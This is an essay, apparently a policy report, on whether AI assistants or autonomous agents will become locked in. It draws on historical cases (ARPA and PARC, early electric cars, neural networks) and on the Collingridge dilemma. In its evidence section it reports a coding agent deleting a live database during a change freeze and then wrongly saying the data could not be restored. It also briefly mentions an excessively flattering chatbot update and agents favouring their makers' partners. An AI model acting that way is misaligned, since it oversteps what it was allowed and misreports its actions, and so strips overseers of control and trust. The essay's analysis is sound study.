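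Cheap chips did at least as much to make that style popular. The microprocessor put a computer's central circuits on one chip, and by the mid-1970s hobbyists and small firms were selling personal computers. The IBM PC of 1981 succeeded without a mouse or windows. Personal computers would therefore have spread without PARC, although they might have stayed hard to use for longer. In the multi-level perspective, falling chip prices were pressure from outside the niche, and without them the Alto would have stayed an expensive laboratory machine.

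ARPA also funded work on automation, and wasn't trying to make augmentation defeat it. Project MAC gave $1 million to MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, and from 1966 to 1972 the agency funded Shakey, a robot that planned its own way around a set of rooms and was, in effect, an early agent. Shakey's engineers worked at the same institute as Engelbart.

Most such systems were too limited to replace people in ordinary work, so for several decades full automation was seldom a practical alternative to tools for thinking. Licklider had guessed that this interim might last 15 years, but it lasted much longer and protected augmentation more effectively than any grant could.

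### Which conditions hold for AI in 2026

The history suggests seven conditions that helped a small protected programme shape a mass technology. One successful case can't prove that any of them was necessary, but they are a reasonable basis for comparison. "AI tools for thinking" here means systems, such as argument maps and ambient editors, that help people reason and choose while leaving the steps to them.

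| Condition | ARPA and PARC, 1962–1984 | AI tools for thinking, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Funding lasts until the tools are usable | Yes, from several sponsors | Possible, since prototypes are cheap |
| Supporters share a specific vision | Largely | No, critics of agents want different things |
| Trained people take the ideas into companies | Yes | Possible, but companies may assign them to agents |
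| An independent fall in costs makes the product affordable | Yes, through cheaper chips | Yes, but agents benefit too |
| Useful parts need little training | Yes for the mouse, no for the keyset | Yes for ambient editors, less so for argument maps |
| The rival way of working is still weak | Yes | No |
| The regime changes slowly enough for lessons to stay useful | Mostly | No |

Money would be less of an obstacle to a similar programme today, because a small team can build on a commercial or open model, whereas ARPA had to pay for computers that barely existed. Still, no foundation could dominate AI research as ARPA, the main sponsor in its field, did with its 1965 budget. In today's money, that budget is less than a third of what OpenAI expected to spend in 2022 alone.

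A foundation could also copy the Office of Naval Research, which often gave small contracts to promising researchers before ARPA supported them on a larger scale. The Air Force did something similar when it paid for half of Engelbart's time. Such grants suit a small sponsor, though they depend on a larger sponsor's willingness to take over.

A more serious problem is that AI tools for thinking now compete with AI agents that can do the work instead. In 1968, a manager who disliked Engelbart's system couldn't buy an agent to write the report. These tools must therefore show an advantage over delegation as well as over pen and paper, such as better decisions or people who can still do the work themselves.

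The speed of change also undermines the usual way of running a niche. Hoogma and colleagues found that the process seemed to take at least five years, which is longer than the time since ChatGPT's release. If a foundation starts a two-year trial comparing an argument-mapping tool with the best available agent, the agent will be obsolete by the end, and the result may be a poor guide to how the tool compares with its successor. In the 1960s, researchers could spend years developing alternatives to the same slow method of submitting programs and waiting for results.

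Rapid change does help a niche in some ways. When companies replace a familiar product every few months, users have to adjust anyway and may be more willing to try something different. A tool that can run on any model also improves with each new model. Openings may therefore come more often than they did for Engelbart, but each is likely to be shorter.

A niche in these conditions should protect a group of users and a set of tasks instead of a particular product. The ten town councils, for example, could keep the same planning disputes as test cases and repeat the comparison with each major new model. The councils would still learn which decisions people want to make themselves and how much practice people need to make them well. That knowledge, and the designers who had learned to use it, would still be useful after any one tool was replaced.

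Rules could shelter such a group for longer than grants can. A council might require a named official to choose and explain each finding in a planning decision, which would create steady demand for tools that help the official reason. But the rule could outlast its usefulness. Niches often have no planned end, so the council could give the rule an expiry date and renew it only if officials with the tools still made better decisions than agents did.

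## How locked-in technologies were displaced

A good alternative may have to wait until something weakens the technology that beat it. Electric cars lost the American market in the 1910s and came back about a century later. Most AI researchers turned away from neural networks around 1970, but neural networks became the field's main method after 2012. In both cases, much of what ended the lock-in came from another industry.

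### When a closed window reopens

The economists Carlota Perez and Luc Soete wrote about "windows of opportunity" in 1988 to explain how poorer countries can overtake richer ones. Perez restates the argument in *Technological Change and Opportunities for Development as a Moving Target* (1999). Newcomers can most easily enter an industry when its technology is either very new or mature. At the start of a technological revolution, investment costs are low, universities hold much of the necessary knowledge, and experience with the old technology can be a hindrance. A mature technology demands little skill, but offers small profits and almost no room for improvement. Between these stages, established firms build know-how that outsiders can't easily obtain.

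*Catch-up cycles and changes in industrial leadership* (Lee and Malerba, 2017) uses "window" for any discontinuity that gives latecomers a chance, and distinguishes three kinds. A technological window opened when consumer electronics went from analogue to digital, which helped Korean firms overtake Japanese ones. A demand window opens when new buyers appear, such as Indians who want low-cost cars, or when a recession makes entry cheaper. Governments can open an institutional window by changing the rules or backing an industry.

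Industry leaders often miss disruptive changes because their existing business is doing well, but some adapt. Japan's camera makers and Korea's memory-chip makers stayed on top for a long time, while Ireland's software industry began to catch up with America's and then stalled. In the simulations in *A history-friendly model of the successive changes in industrial leadership* (Landini, Lee and Malerba, 2017), whether challengers overtook the leader depended partly on the size of the disruption and the strength of the lock-in.

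These studies concern countries and firms, but Arthur's payoff table can show how a discontinuity reopens a contest between technologies. Suppose technology A leads by 50 adopters. R-types then gain 7 more from A than from B, and S-types gain 3 more, so everyone chooses A. If an invention makes B worth 2 more, nobody changes their choice, and if it makes B worth 8 more, everybody switches. The contest reopens only if the improvement is between 3 and 7, because then S-types switch and R-types don't. At exactly 5, the two types disagree as much as they did at the start, and five extra adopters can again raise a technology's chance of winning from 50% to 62.5%. A small actor therefore has the most influence after a discontinuity that ends the leader's lock-in without locking in its rival.

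### Why early electric cars lost

In 1900, American firms made fewer petrol cars than steam or electric ones. Census figures quoted by Foreman-Peck, in *'Technological Lock-in' and the Power Source for the Motor Car*, put that year's output at 1,681 steam cars, 1,575 electric cars (about 38% of the total) and 936 cars with internal combustion engines. By 1904 American firms were making 21,692 cars a year, and all but 300 had internal combustion engines.

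The first practical electric cars were clean and quiet, but they needed recharging every 16 miles and new batteries at least every other year. They also cost nearly twice as much as petrol cars.

Foreman-Peck doubts that chance had much to do with their defeat or that of steam. American makers liked steam at first because steam cars were cheap to build and ran on plentiful oil and water. Europeans paid perhaps twice as much for petrol and concentrated on internal combustion, which improved quickly. Average speeds in French road races rose from about 12 miles an hour in 1895 to 31 in 1900, though the distances varied. American firms then adopted the European technology and dropped steam before mass production had given petrol cars an advantage of scale. This is hard to reconcile with Arthur's suggestion that a few temporarily better petrol designs tipped the market.

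Foreman-Peck also calculates that if steam had had a 50% chance of winning in each of four countries, it would have lost in all four only 6.25% of the time (0.5⁴). But this assumes that the outcomes were independent. Carmakers, including American ones, copied designs across borders, so an early success in one country could have influenced the others.

The case against electric cars seems to have weakened as the cars improved. Taalbi and Nielsen (2021), in *The role of energy infrastructure in shaping early adoption*, analysed more than 36,000 American car models and concluded that the slow spread of electricity grids was a key influence on what manufacturers built. In Scientific American's *The New Deal Came Too Late for Electric Vehicles*, they add that the average range had reached about 90 miles by the 1910s, and that electric cars were not expensive for their performance. Most American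 households still had poor electricity or none in the early 1930s. In their model, grids that spread 15 or 20 years earlier would have tipped the balance towards electric cars, especially in cities. Bakker (2021), in *Infrastructure killed the electric car*, reports their estimate that electric cars would have had a market share of 68 to 79% if grids had spread 20 years earlier.

The historian David Kirsch puts more weight on how companies organised the business. The Electric Vehicle Company launched a cab service in New York in 1897, offering transport instead of selling cars. In *The Electric Vehicle and the Burden of History*, Kirsch imagines a system in which electric vehicles handled some kinds of transport and petrol vehicles the rest. Organised support for electric vehicles began only in 1909. *Distant dream*, a review in Down To Earth, quotes Kirsch's view that the urban service market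 might have become self-sustaining if the industry had organised itself by 1900.

Of these explanations, only Kirsch's leaves much room for a small intervention to have made a difference. No foundation could have wired American homes 15 years early, but setting up a trade association is a modest task. Kirsch thinks an association might have saved an urban service, but not that it would have defeated the petrol car.

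Other industries then strengthened the position of petrol cars. *Escaping Lock-in* (Cowan and Hulten, 1996) argues that earlier research concentrated on feedback within an industry and neglected feedback between industries. For example, a new filling station made petrol cars more useful to everyone nearby, and more petrol cars made it worth opening more stations. American electric cars survived in a few cities until about 1917. After that, most electric vehicles were specialised ones, such as forklift trucks and British milk floats.

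### How electric cars came back

The first serious attempt to reverse the electric car's defeat began in 1990, when California ordered large carmakers to make 2% of the cars they sold there emission-free by 1998, rising to 10% by 2003. General Motors and Toyota wanted to use a rechargeable battery from a small company called Ovonic. Ovonic had developed the battery for consumer electronics, and adapting it to cars was difficult (Eisler 2021, *Public policy industrial innovation and the zero emission vehicle*).

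The industry also fought the rule. Eisler (2017), in *Materials research super batteries and the technopolitics of electric automobility*, mentions Kirsch's theory that one of the industry's tactics was to invoke an imaginary "super battery". Waiting for such a battery would let carmakers put off selling electric cars indefinitely. California relaxed its requirements, and General Motors recalled and crushed nearly all of its electric cars in the early 2000s, according to Technology and Society's *Book Review* of Eisler's history of the subject.

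By then millions of people had a better battery in their phones and laptops. Sony had begun selling lithium-ion cells for camcorders in 1991, and the makers of laptops and phones had paid for years of improvements. Two Silicon Valley engineers founded Tesla in 2003, and its first car, which went on sale in 2008, ran on several thousand small cells of the kind used in laptops. The Chinese company BYD made phone batteries before it moved into cars, later with help from generous state subsidies. Both companies came from outside the established car industry, although BYD also sold purely petrol cars until 2022.

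Governments also helped displace locked-in technologies. Norway, for example, exempted electric cars from its heavy taxes on new vehicles. *Technology Adoption and Early Network Infrastructure Provision* (2022) examined sales in 422 Norwegian municipalities from 2010 to 2017, including places that previously had no charging stations. Its results support building chargers early, both because chargers and cars make each other more valuable and because drivers worry about running out of power.

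The cost of lithium-ion battery packs fell from more than $1,000 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to a little over $100 in 2025. Electric cars, including plug-in hybrids, rose from about 4% of new cars sold worldwide in 2020 to 14% in 2022 and about a quarter in 2025. Petrol still powers most cars on the road because cars last for many years. Taalbi and Nielsen estimate that replacing the petrol cars sold today will take 20 years.

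Electronics firms were responsible for only part of the fall in battery prices. They made lithium-ion cells good enough for an expensive car, but most of the later demand came from cars, and subsidies supported much of it. Cowan and Hulten expected something close to this in 1996. They doubted that change would be rapid, but thought regulation could create enough niche markets for electric cars to benefit from positive feedback of their own.

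### Neural networks from 1969 to 2012

A neural network learns by adjusting the strength of connections between simple units. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built an early version, the perceptron, which had a single layer of adjustable connections. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved that such machines had severe limits.

The simplest example is a unit that should switch on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. The unit multiplies each input by a weight and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. It must stay off when both inputs are off, so the threshold can't be below zero. It must switch on for either input alone, so each weight must exceed the threshold. But then the two weights together also exceed the threshold, so whatever the weights, the unit wrongly switches on when both inputs are on.

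A second layer solves the problem. One unit can detect that at least one input is on, another can detect that both are on, and a third can turn on when the first is on and the second is off. Minsky and Papert suspected that research on networks with more layers would be sterile, and no practical way to train them was widely known yet. Support for neural networks declined in the following years.

The book probably wasn't the only reason. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, notes that mainstream researchers from the 1960s to the mid-1980s favoured symbolic AI, in which people write facts and rules for a program to follow. That approach suited the computers of the time and the field's main programming languages, LISP and Prolog, which were awkward for building neural networks.

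A few groups kept working on neural networks. In Japan, Kunihiko Fukushima built a layered network for recognising patterns. In the 1980s David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and others popularised backpropagation, a method that works out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts the connection accordingly. Yann LeCun combined backpropagation with a design similar to Fukushima's in 1989. From 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research supported a small programme that Hinton led. Most of the necessary algorithms existed more than 20 years before neural networks became dominant.

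These researchers lacked cheap computers suited to training neural networks. Training mostly consists of multiplying large grids of numbers, and many of those multiplications can run at the same time. Ordinary processors, however, handled instructions largely one after another and lost time moving data to and from memory. Engineers built specialised machines in the 1980s and 1990s, but many suited logic programs better than neural networks, and those designed for neural networks were too expensive to keep improving without a consumer market.

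Video games provided that market. A graphics processing unit, or GPU, calculates the colours of many points on a screen at once, which requires much the same arithmetic as training a neural network. Researchers began using GPUs for this training in the 2000s. Hooker illustrates the gain with two projects. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

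The turning point was the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs had five guesses to match each photograph to one of 1,000 categories. Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a neural network trained on two gaming GPUs. It failed on 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the best rival. Most of the field switched to neural networks within a few years, and by 2015 the best error rate was below 4%. Besides GPUs, the winning network needed over a million labelled photographs, which the internet had made easier to collect.

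### The hardware lottery

Hooker argues from this history that a research idea can win a "hardware lottery", meaning that it prevails because it suits existing hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. An idea that loses can look like a failure for decades. Charles Babbage designed a general-purpose computer in 1837 but never built it, partly because he couldn't get parts made precisely enough.

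The available hardware once held neural networks back, but it now favours them. Chipmakers design for the calculations that today's networks use, so unusual kinds of network run slowly. Hooker's example is the capsule network, which its inventors hoped would recognise objects from different angles more reliably. It ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on specialised chips. When Hooker was writing, a new generation of chips typically cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years to produce, so chipmakers preferred to design for methods that already had paying users.

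*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the argument to generative AI. Companies optimise chips for transformers, which could lead researchers to neglect text diffusion, a method that refines a whole passage at once, even if diffusion would be better in the long run.

As Hooker acknowledges, nobody can rerun history with different chips, so we can't know whether capsule networks would have disappointed on any machine. Hardware and algorithms also influence each other. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) advises researchers to anticipate new hardware and write algorithms for it before it is widely available, which also gives manufacturers a reason to build it. Fukushima and LeCun had methods ready when suitable chips arrived, though they couldn't have known that demand for video games would fund those chips.

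The hardware lottery affects the choice between assistants and agents less directly, since both can run on the same chips. It matters more for alternatives that need a different kind of model.

### What the two reversals have in common

| | Electric cars | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Time out of favour | About 90 years in the United States | About 40 years, with a partial revival in the 1980s |
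| Outside cause | Batteries for camcorders, laptops and phones | Graphics chips for games |
| Who kept the alternative alive | Makers of specialised vehicles, then carmakers under pressure from California | A few university groups |
| Cost of keeping it alive | Low until 1990, then high | Mostly salaries and small grants |
| Cost of switching back | Factories, chargers and large subsidies | New software and affordable chips |

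Both histories fit the general claim that lock-in ends when a neighbouring industry makes a key component cheap and somebody has kept an alternative ready to use it. Neural networks fit it better, because Hinton's group could buy gaming GPUs in a shop and apply methods that researchers had been developing for decades. Electric cars depended more on governments, and Tesla learned little about building a fast car from forklifts and milk floats. Electric motors had improved mostly in trains and factories, which means that much of the alternative survived outside the car industry.

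The claim also implies that preserving an option can cost much less than making it win. A few research groups could afford to keep neural network research going, but none could have paid to develop GPUs, and they didn't have to. This is encouraging for small actors if they can wait and the right component gets cheaper.

### Alternatives that didn't return

These two cases, like ChatGPT's launch and the ARPA programme, attract attention because they succeeded. The steam car is a useful check because it never came back, even though it outsold the petrol car in America in 1900, enthusiasts kept old models running, and California tested steam buses in the early 1970s in search of cleaner exhaust.

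One explanation for why steam cars did not displace petrol cars supports the general claim that displacement needs an outside cause. A steam engine burns fuel to heat water and uses the steam to drive the car, so it wastes more energy than an engine that burns fuel inside its cylinders. Steam had people to maintain it, but no neighbouring industry produced a cheap component that removed this disadvantage.

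A cheap component and a maintained alternative are not enough to displace a locked-in technology. The component must also remove whatever was holding the alternative back. Small groups kept working on symbolic AI after neural networks took over, and computing became vastly cheaper for them too, but programmers still had to write the rules, and symbolic AI hasn't regained its position as the field's main approach. Similarly, most computers now offer the Dvorak keyboard layout as a free setting, but hardly anyone uses it, since typists would still have to retrain.

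With that amendment, the claim fits all these cases, but it becomes less useful for prediction, because the obstacle that disappeared is easy to identify once a technology has returned. An advocate who uses the claim should name the obstacle in advance. For argument-mapping tools, it might be the labour of turning a long discussion into a diagram. Language models have already made that much easier, so if people still don't adopt the tools, the obstacle was probably something else, such as a lack of interest in seeing arguments laid out.

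### Whether AI deepens existing paths in science

Mabrok (2026), in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, warns that AI may become a "lock-in amplifier" for science, making established frameworks harder to displace. Most scientific AI tools speed up work within existing frameworks, for instance by running the usual simulations faster. This makes each framework more productive, so scientists give up more if they abandon it for an unproven one. AI models are also trained on existing papers, most of which assume those frameworks.

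Mabrok thinks AI could have the opposite effect if people designed it for exploration. Old papers contain abandoned ideas as well as successful ones, and an AI system has no career that depends on either. Haithem Taha, an aerospace engineer, used a nineteenth-century principle to develop a new theory of how wings produce lift. The pioneers of flight had never applied that principle to the problem. An AI system could search for more matches between forgotten methods and open problems.

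The evidence on scientific topics is mixed. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't. But papers that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics as a group, and were associated with 22% less engagement between scientists. The paper suggests that AI draws scientists towards topics with plenty of data. Most of the papers examined predate large language models, and the comparison can't fully separate the effect of AI from the kinds of topic that attract its users.

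Two newer studies suggest the opposite. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) associates AI adoption with greater novelty, although the benefit depends on how scientists use it. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) studied AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. After its release, basic research on proteins with previously unknown structures grew by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins whose structures were already known. Hill and Stein found no similar shift in early drug development.

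None of these studies directly tests Mabrok's warning. A biologist who uses AlphaFold to study a neglected protein explores a new topic within an established framework. The same could happen with ways of using AI if coding agents help developers produce thousands of new products, nearly all of which are agents.

### How new models could reopen the choice or undo a success

It took about 90 years for electric cars to get a suitable battery, whereas AI companies release new models every few months. Each release could change the technology enough for a neglected approach to compete again. If so, missing the current window would matter less than the argument for early steering implies, and an advocate of AI tools for thinking could reasonably keep prototypes and skilled users ready for the next opportunity.

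But frequent openings weaken the sixth premise, that the result will last. Suppose two generations of models appear each year, and each has a 10% chance of reopening the contest. A paradigm that wins now has only a 35% chance of going five years without a new contest (0.9¹⁰). If each new contest is even, the early winner has a 67% chance of being ahead after five years, and the early loser has a 33% chance. Winning early still helps, but the advantage is about 35 percentage points, compared with 100 if the result were permanent.

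These invented figures are based on the assumption that new models improve assistants and agents equally, leaving the gap between them unchanged. That may not be true. A model that can work unsupervised for longer mainly helps agents. If most new models are like this, each release will add to the agents' lead, and a campaign for assistants will have a larger advantage to overcome. A serious accident might suddenly shift the advantage toward assistants by making firms want a person to choose the steps again. A model that is unusually good at explaining its reasoning to the person making the decision might also do so.

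The companies that lead in agents also sell assistants, so they can respond to such a change more easily than petrol carmakers could to batteries. That may speed up a return to assistants if customers want one. For the same reason, a campaign that persuades those companies to favour assistants today could lose its gains the next time they change their default settings. Skills, laws and workplace routines change more slowly than products, so if a campaign changes them, its gains are more likely to last through several generations of models.

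## The Collingridge dilemma applied to assistants and agents

Skills and laws that change slowly would preserve a campaign's mistakes as well as its gains, so it matters whether anyone can yet tell which paradigm is better. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why people tend to learn such things late. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, change is slow and expensive. His example, which Croy (1996) discusses in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, was the car. In 1908 people could easily have altered how cars were designed or used, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution, which is obvious today, when changing how people use cars is hard.

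### Knowledge and power

The dilemma combines a problem of information with a problem of power, and solving one doesn't solve the other. A government that knew exactly how agents affect people's skills might still be unable to change how firms work, while an AI company can quickly change its default settings but may not know whether the change would be an improvement.

The argument for early steering depends on our having information and power at the same time. Its fifth premise, that we can tell which outcome is better, is about information, while the third and fourth are about power. Each premise may be true at some date, but if Collingridge was right, the fifth becomes more likely to be true as the third and fourth become less likely.

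Collingridge thought mistakes were inevitable and didn't expect better forecasting to solve the dilemma, so he advised people to make decisions they could easily correct. A decision is correctable if people can discover a mistake quickly, the mistake does little damage in the meantime, and they can undo it cheaply. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) explains what this involves in practice, including keeping several options available, preferring those with low fixed costs, and continuing to monitor a technology after it is established. Collingridge's warning signs of an inflexible technology were long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. A subscription to a coding agent has none of these features, but a firm that has dismissed everyone who could do the work without the agent would need a long time to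 replace them.

Collingridge also described a "hedging circle" in energy planning. Planners built extra power stations in case demand grew, consumers adjusted to the plentiful supply, and the growth in demand then seemed to confirm the forecast. Forecasts that delegation to AI will spread could be self-fulfilling in the same way.

### Foresight, delayed control and divided authority

Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, identify and question three assumptions behind the dilemma, about time, knowledge and power. They also note that Collingridge was vague about what counts as "early" and "late". This vagueness is a practical difficulty for AI because the parts of a product differ in age. In late 2026, it is late to influence the chat window but still fairly early to influence teams of agents.

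The dilemma's assumption that harms are hard to foresee early is too pessimistic in some cases. Parson (2016), in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, points out that a new technology can cause harm in a familiar way. For example, engineers can predict the pollution from a new engine if they know what it burns. Parson therefore expects more trouble from newly discovered causes of harm than from new technologies. An agent that deletes the wrong files poses a familiar risk, since programmers have long used backups and restricted permissions to guard against faulty software. Effects that depend on how people respond to a technology are much harder to foresee. Parson also warns that the term "artificial intelligence" covers many different capabilities, which makes it easy to regulate too much or too little.

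Control doesn't always decline steadily either. Car makers put millions of dirty cars on the road before regulators forced them to reduce emissions. As traffic grew, it became easier to show that emission controls were necessary, and engineers showed that they were affordable. But Parson adds that this pattern counts as success only if the damage in the meantime isn't sudden or irreversible.

Croy objects to flexibility as a remedy because it costs money, and nobody can judge how much to buy without some idea of the mistakes to come. In 1908, for example, nobody could have said what it would cost to monitor air pollution, or that it was worth monitoring. Croy suggests that people develop varied options while they know little, and make sure some are easy to correct. This is more realistic than requiring every technology to be reversible, which Liebert and Schmidt think could stop new technologies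 altogether.

Finally, society does not decide as a single actor. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a 600-page book on the architectures of global AI governance, notes that the book never mentions an architect. Developers, buyers and governments differ in what they know and what they control. Competition can also keep each of them from using their power, because a company that slows down alone may lose customers.

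### Late 2022, early 2025 and late 2026

In late 2022, the best evidence about assistants concerned speed. GitHub had reported that September that programmers using its Copilot tool finished a set exercise in 71 minutes on average, compared with 161 minutes for those without it. An early sign of harm came within a week of ChatGPT's launch, when the programming site Stack Overflow banned answers written with it because too many were wrong but looked plausible. Nobody had measured how chatbots affected users' skills, but in 2013 the US aviation regulator had urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of automated systems could weaken their manual skills. Concerns about misuse still rested mostly on forecasts, and most agents were research prototypes.

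By early 2025, researchers had tested assistants in many experiments. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) cites several that found productivity gains, especially among less experienced workers. There was also good evidence that assistants could harm learning. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024), nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school pupils practised mathematics with a standard chatbot, with a version that gave hints prepared by teachers, or without AI. Pupils with the standard chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than pupils without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam where nobody could use AI. The version with hints largely removed this loss. On misuse, Microsoft and OpenAI had reported in 2024 that hackers linked to four governments were using chatbots for tasks such as research and translation.

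People knew much less about agents. OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser, in January 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Code the following month. In OpenAI's tests, the model behind Operator completed 38% of a standard set of computer tasks, compared with 72% for people. Buyers therefore knew agents were unreliable, but not whether supervising them saved time. The trial in which AI coding tools slowed developers down wasn't published until July.

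Since then, the evidence on accidents has arrived fastest. In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on changes, then wrongly reported that the data couldn't be restored. Anthropic reported serious misuse that November, saying that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations and that a few of the attacks had succeeded. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes growing use of autonomous agents and growing misuse of AI, and puts the number of people affected by AI safety incidents in the millions. More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). According to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, they found that oversight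 becomes harder as systems become more autonomous, and that safeguards remain inadequate for many high-stakes uses.

Skill loss takes longer to detect. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied Polish clinics that had introduced a tool for highlighting suspicious growths. Doctors working without the tool found precancerous growths in 28% of examinations before it was introduced and 22% afterwards. The study compared two periods and didn't assign doctors at random, so something else may explain part of the fall. The tool left every step to the doctor, so this is evidence of harm from an assistant rather than an agent. Few people have supervised agents for much more than a year, so the long-term effect on their skills is largely unknown.

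What each group could change also differed by date.

| | Developers | Buyers | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | Whether to release a general chatbot, and in what form | Almost everything, since few depended on AI | Laws still in draft, such as the EU's AI Act, but with little evidence to guide them |
| Early 2025 | How much new agents could do without approval | Which tasks to delegate, before reorganising jobs around agents | Rules for agents, before many firms relied on them |
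| Late 2026 | Default settings and permissions, but hardly whether agents are on sale | Suppliers quite easily, skills and routines less easily | Liability and high-stakes uses, but against a larger industry |

People have kept or gained some power to steer AI assistants as the technology has spread. EU lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models to the AI Act after ChatGPT appeared, and the Act came into force in 2024, giving governments powers they had lacked in 2022. Developers can still reverse some decisions quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, days after releasing it.

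But withdrawing an update doesn't undo what a system has already done. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency shut-offs and rollbacks may not work when agents take irreversible actions. Close oversight could prevent some of those actions, but it is costly and removes much of the benefit of delegating. Buyers have probably lost the most power to change course, because their staff can lose a skill long before anyone measures the loss.

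### Act, wait or pay for flexibility

When a choice must be made before the evidence is in, the best option depends on how much it will cost to change course later. Suppose a benefits agency must choose between having AI agents process its claims and having caseworkers process them with AI assistants. All the figures here are invented. There is a 60% chance that agents will prove $10 million better than assistants over the long run, and a 40% chance that they will prove $20 million worse. The agency will find out which in two years. Assume both do equally well until then. Switching from agents back to assistants would cost $4 million today, but the cost rises as caseworkers leave or get out of practice.

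The agency could commit permanently to assistants now, which is the zero baseline for comparing the options. It could adopt agents and wait for the evidence. Or it could adopt agents but spend $2 million to have caseworkers decide some claims themselves, which would keep them in practice and halve the cost of going back to assistants.

| Growth in the cost of going back | Cost after two years | Act now | Adopt agents and wait | Pay to keep both options open |
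|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% a year | $6.25m | 0 | **$3.5m** | $2.75m |
| Doubles each year | $16m | 0 | −$0.4m | **$0.8m** |
| Triples each year | $36m | **0** | −$2m | −$3.2m |

In the middle row, waiting brings an expected gain of $6 million (60% of $10 million) and an expected cost of $6.4 million (40% of $16 million). In the bottom row, going back would cost more than the harm, so an agency that had merely waited would keep the bad agents. Waiting is best if the cost of going back grows by less than about 58% a year, paying for flexibility is best if it grows by between about 58% and 124%, and committing to assistants is best if it grows faster than that.

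The agency may do better to keep its assistants for two years and then decide. If other agencies' experience supplies the evidence, and adopting agents later costs nothing extra, waiting is worth $6 million however fast the cost of going back rises. Economists call the gain from postponing an irreversible decision until more is known quasi-option value, which OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains with the example of clearing a forest. Here the quasi-option value is the full $6 million, because the best permanent commitment the agency could make now is worth nothing.

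But somebody has to produce the evidence. Hanemann notes in *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) that the original argument for waiting assumed that information would arrive whether or not anyone went ahead. Acemoglu and Lensman make a similar assumption about AI in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), and conclude that adoption should be gradual when some sectors can't switch back. They suggest that schools, for example, might be unable to remove chatbots even after learning that the chatbots harmed students. In their model, faster technical progress can be a reason for slower adoption, because a more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong.

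Gans objects that many harms appear only when people use a technology. If they can easily abandon it, rapid adoption exposes the harms sooner. If they can't, an optimist should slow down, but even a pessimist may gain from a limited trial. The objection applies more to skill loss, which appears only after people have worked with a system for months, than to accidents, many of which developers can discover by testing agents on copies of real systems. To measure skill loss without exposing every caseworker to the risk, a few agencies could adopt agents while similar ones kept assistants.

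Gans also recommends funding neglected designs, because regulators can't move people to an alternative that nobody has developed. A small actor could do this, much as a few university groups kept neural network research going.

### Whether assistants are the better outcome

The strongest reason to doubt the fifth premise is that assistants cause harms of their own, some of them through the conversation that is supposed to keep a person in charge. In a four-week trial of almost 1,000 people, which OpenAI and MIT published in March 2025, participants who used ChatGPT more each day reported more loneliness and more emotional dependence on it. But participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may have talked to it more.

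The evidence on persuasion is stronger. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training models to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive, and the methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the models' claims less accurate. These results weaken Acemoglu's case for advisers, which relies on a person making the final choice. That person's approval is less of a safeguard if the adviser can change what they believe. Proposals for non-agentic AI face the same problem, since a system can persuade people without taking any action.

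These harms may also be harder to govern than agents' accidents. If an agent deletes a database, the owner complains the same day, but dependence on an assistant develops gradually and varies with how each person responds, which puts it among the risks that Parson considers difficult. The shortage of dramatic incidents involving assistants is therefore weak evidence that they are safer than agents.

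Defenders of assistants can reply that dependence and persuasion come from chatty, human-like products, not from letting people choose the steps. An argument map, for example, can assist people without simulating friendship. Many agents also take instructions through a chat window, so replacing assistants with agents wouldn't remove the chat. And an agent that shops for a user can favour its maker's partners without persuading the user. The Turkish experiment supports this reply, because a redesign removed most of the harm while leaving the steps to the pupils.

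The reply is persuasive, but it also undermines the claim that assistants are better in general. If design matters this much, a successful campaign for "assistants" might mainly promote the standard chatbot, which harmed the pupils. The evidence supports narrower preferences. A person should probably have to approve any action that could irreversibly harm others before an AI takes it, and students should do the steps they are meant to be learning.

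Someone who isn't sure which paradigm is better can still push for measures that would be useful under either. Regular practice without AI might help both a doctor who uses an assistant and a programmer who supervises agents keep their skills. If the practice proves unnecessary, a hospital or software firm can stop it the following week and will have lost only the time spent on it.

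## Signs that the window is open, closing or closed

An advocate who knows what they prefer still needs to know whether there is time to act on it. The third premise of the argument for early steering is that reinforcement isn't yet decisive, but rapid growth in the use of agents can look like proof that it already is. It helps to decide what an open or a closed contest would look like before examining the figures, because people can fit almost any figure to a conclusion they already hold.

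### Seven signs to check

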